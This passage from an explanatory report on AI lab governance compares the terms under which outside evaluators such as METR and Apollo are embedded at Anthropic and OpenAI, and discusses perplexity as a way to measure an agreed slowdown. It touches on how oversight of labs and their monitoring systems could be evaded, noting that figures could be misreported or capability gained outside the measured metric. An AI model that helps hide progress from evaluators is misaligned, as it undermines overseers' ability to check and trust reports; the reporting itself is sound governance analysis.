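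METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. The American Conservative replies that some of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. These ties are a good reason to have several evaluators with different funders, though they do not show that METR's findings are biased.

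OpenAI took longer and offered less. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and on November 16 the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out Apollo's terms. An NPR report, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), describes the limits on talking to staff. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

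| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Team** | Six people | Six people for four months |
| **Access** | Office space, company hardware and most internal systems | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| **Restrictions** | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not pre-approved |
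| **Publication** | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | Two reports, from which OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information |

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, considers employee interviews important because "they tell you what you're missing," but she said that only two of the four organizations seemed really able to talk to employees.

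OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, thought the company was quietly retreating from Altman's promise. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, so he knew the subject well, though he may also have a grievance about being fired. The published terms support his view that the access is not employee-like.

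They probably do satisfy the Accord, which requires only an independent assessment of a company's controls. OpenAI said its program supported that commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to bring them in voluntarily, but noted that its announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. California sued OpenAI the same week over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents, and a state court can impose penalties that the Accord lacks.

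### Measuring the pace

METR now works inside both of the leading labs. In principle, it could tell each lab, without revealing trade secrets, whether the other was keeping to an agreed pace. But its two assessments at OpenAI are about alignment and monitoring, and the labs have not agreed on a pace.

In November OpenAI suggested a way to measure a slowdown. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the company published figures on how its models' perplexity had changed over time and asked other labs to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it falls as the model improves in pretraining. If every lab published comparable figures, outsiders could see whether progress was speeding up.

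This partly answers Sinha's objection that nobody can see the rate of self-improvement from outside. But a lab could misreport its figures unless evaluators checked them, and it could keep its perplexity steady while making its models much more capable through reinforcement learning. Labs would also have to test their models on the same text, because perplexity depends on the text as well as the model. A useful speed limit would probably have to combine several measures, including computing power and the share of research that AI does.

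### Did development slow down?

By early December, there was no sign that AI development had slowed. OpenAI released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, in November. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, appeared the same month. METR had found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Releases are an imperfect measure, since some of the training behind November's models may have happened before Amodei's essay. The labs also accepted some delays for safety, including OpenAI's summer pause and the month or more that Anthropic spent protecting a new model against theft. They might have gone even faster without the year's warnings. But each company chose its own delays, and none agreed to a common limit.

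Anthropic had not broken its June promise, because no rival had verifiably slowed down. OpenAI had not clearly broken Pachocki's promise either, because his wording let the company decide when holding back was necessary. The year's firmest promises were about who could look inside the labs, and those were the ones the labs at least partly kept.

Amodei returned to the subject in early December in a second essay, which Mowshowitz reviews in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei listed five elements that any effective AI law should contain, and opposed a broad federal ban on state AI laws. He also defended the idea of a race to the top. He wrote that new recruits often choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, and that rivals become much more interested in that practice when the recruits tell them so. Mowshowitz replied that racing to superintelligence in order to set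 an example encourages other labs to race as well. He added that a lab can set an example from second place, as Amodei admits.
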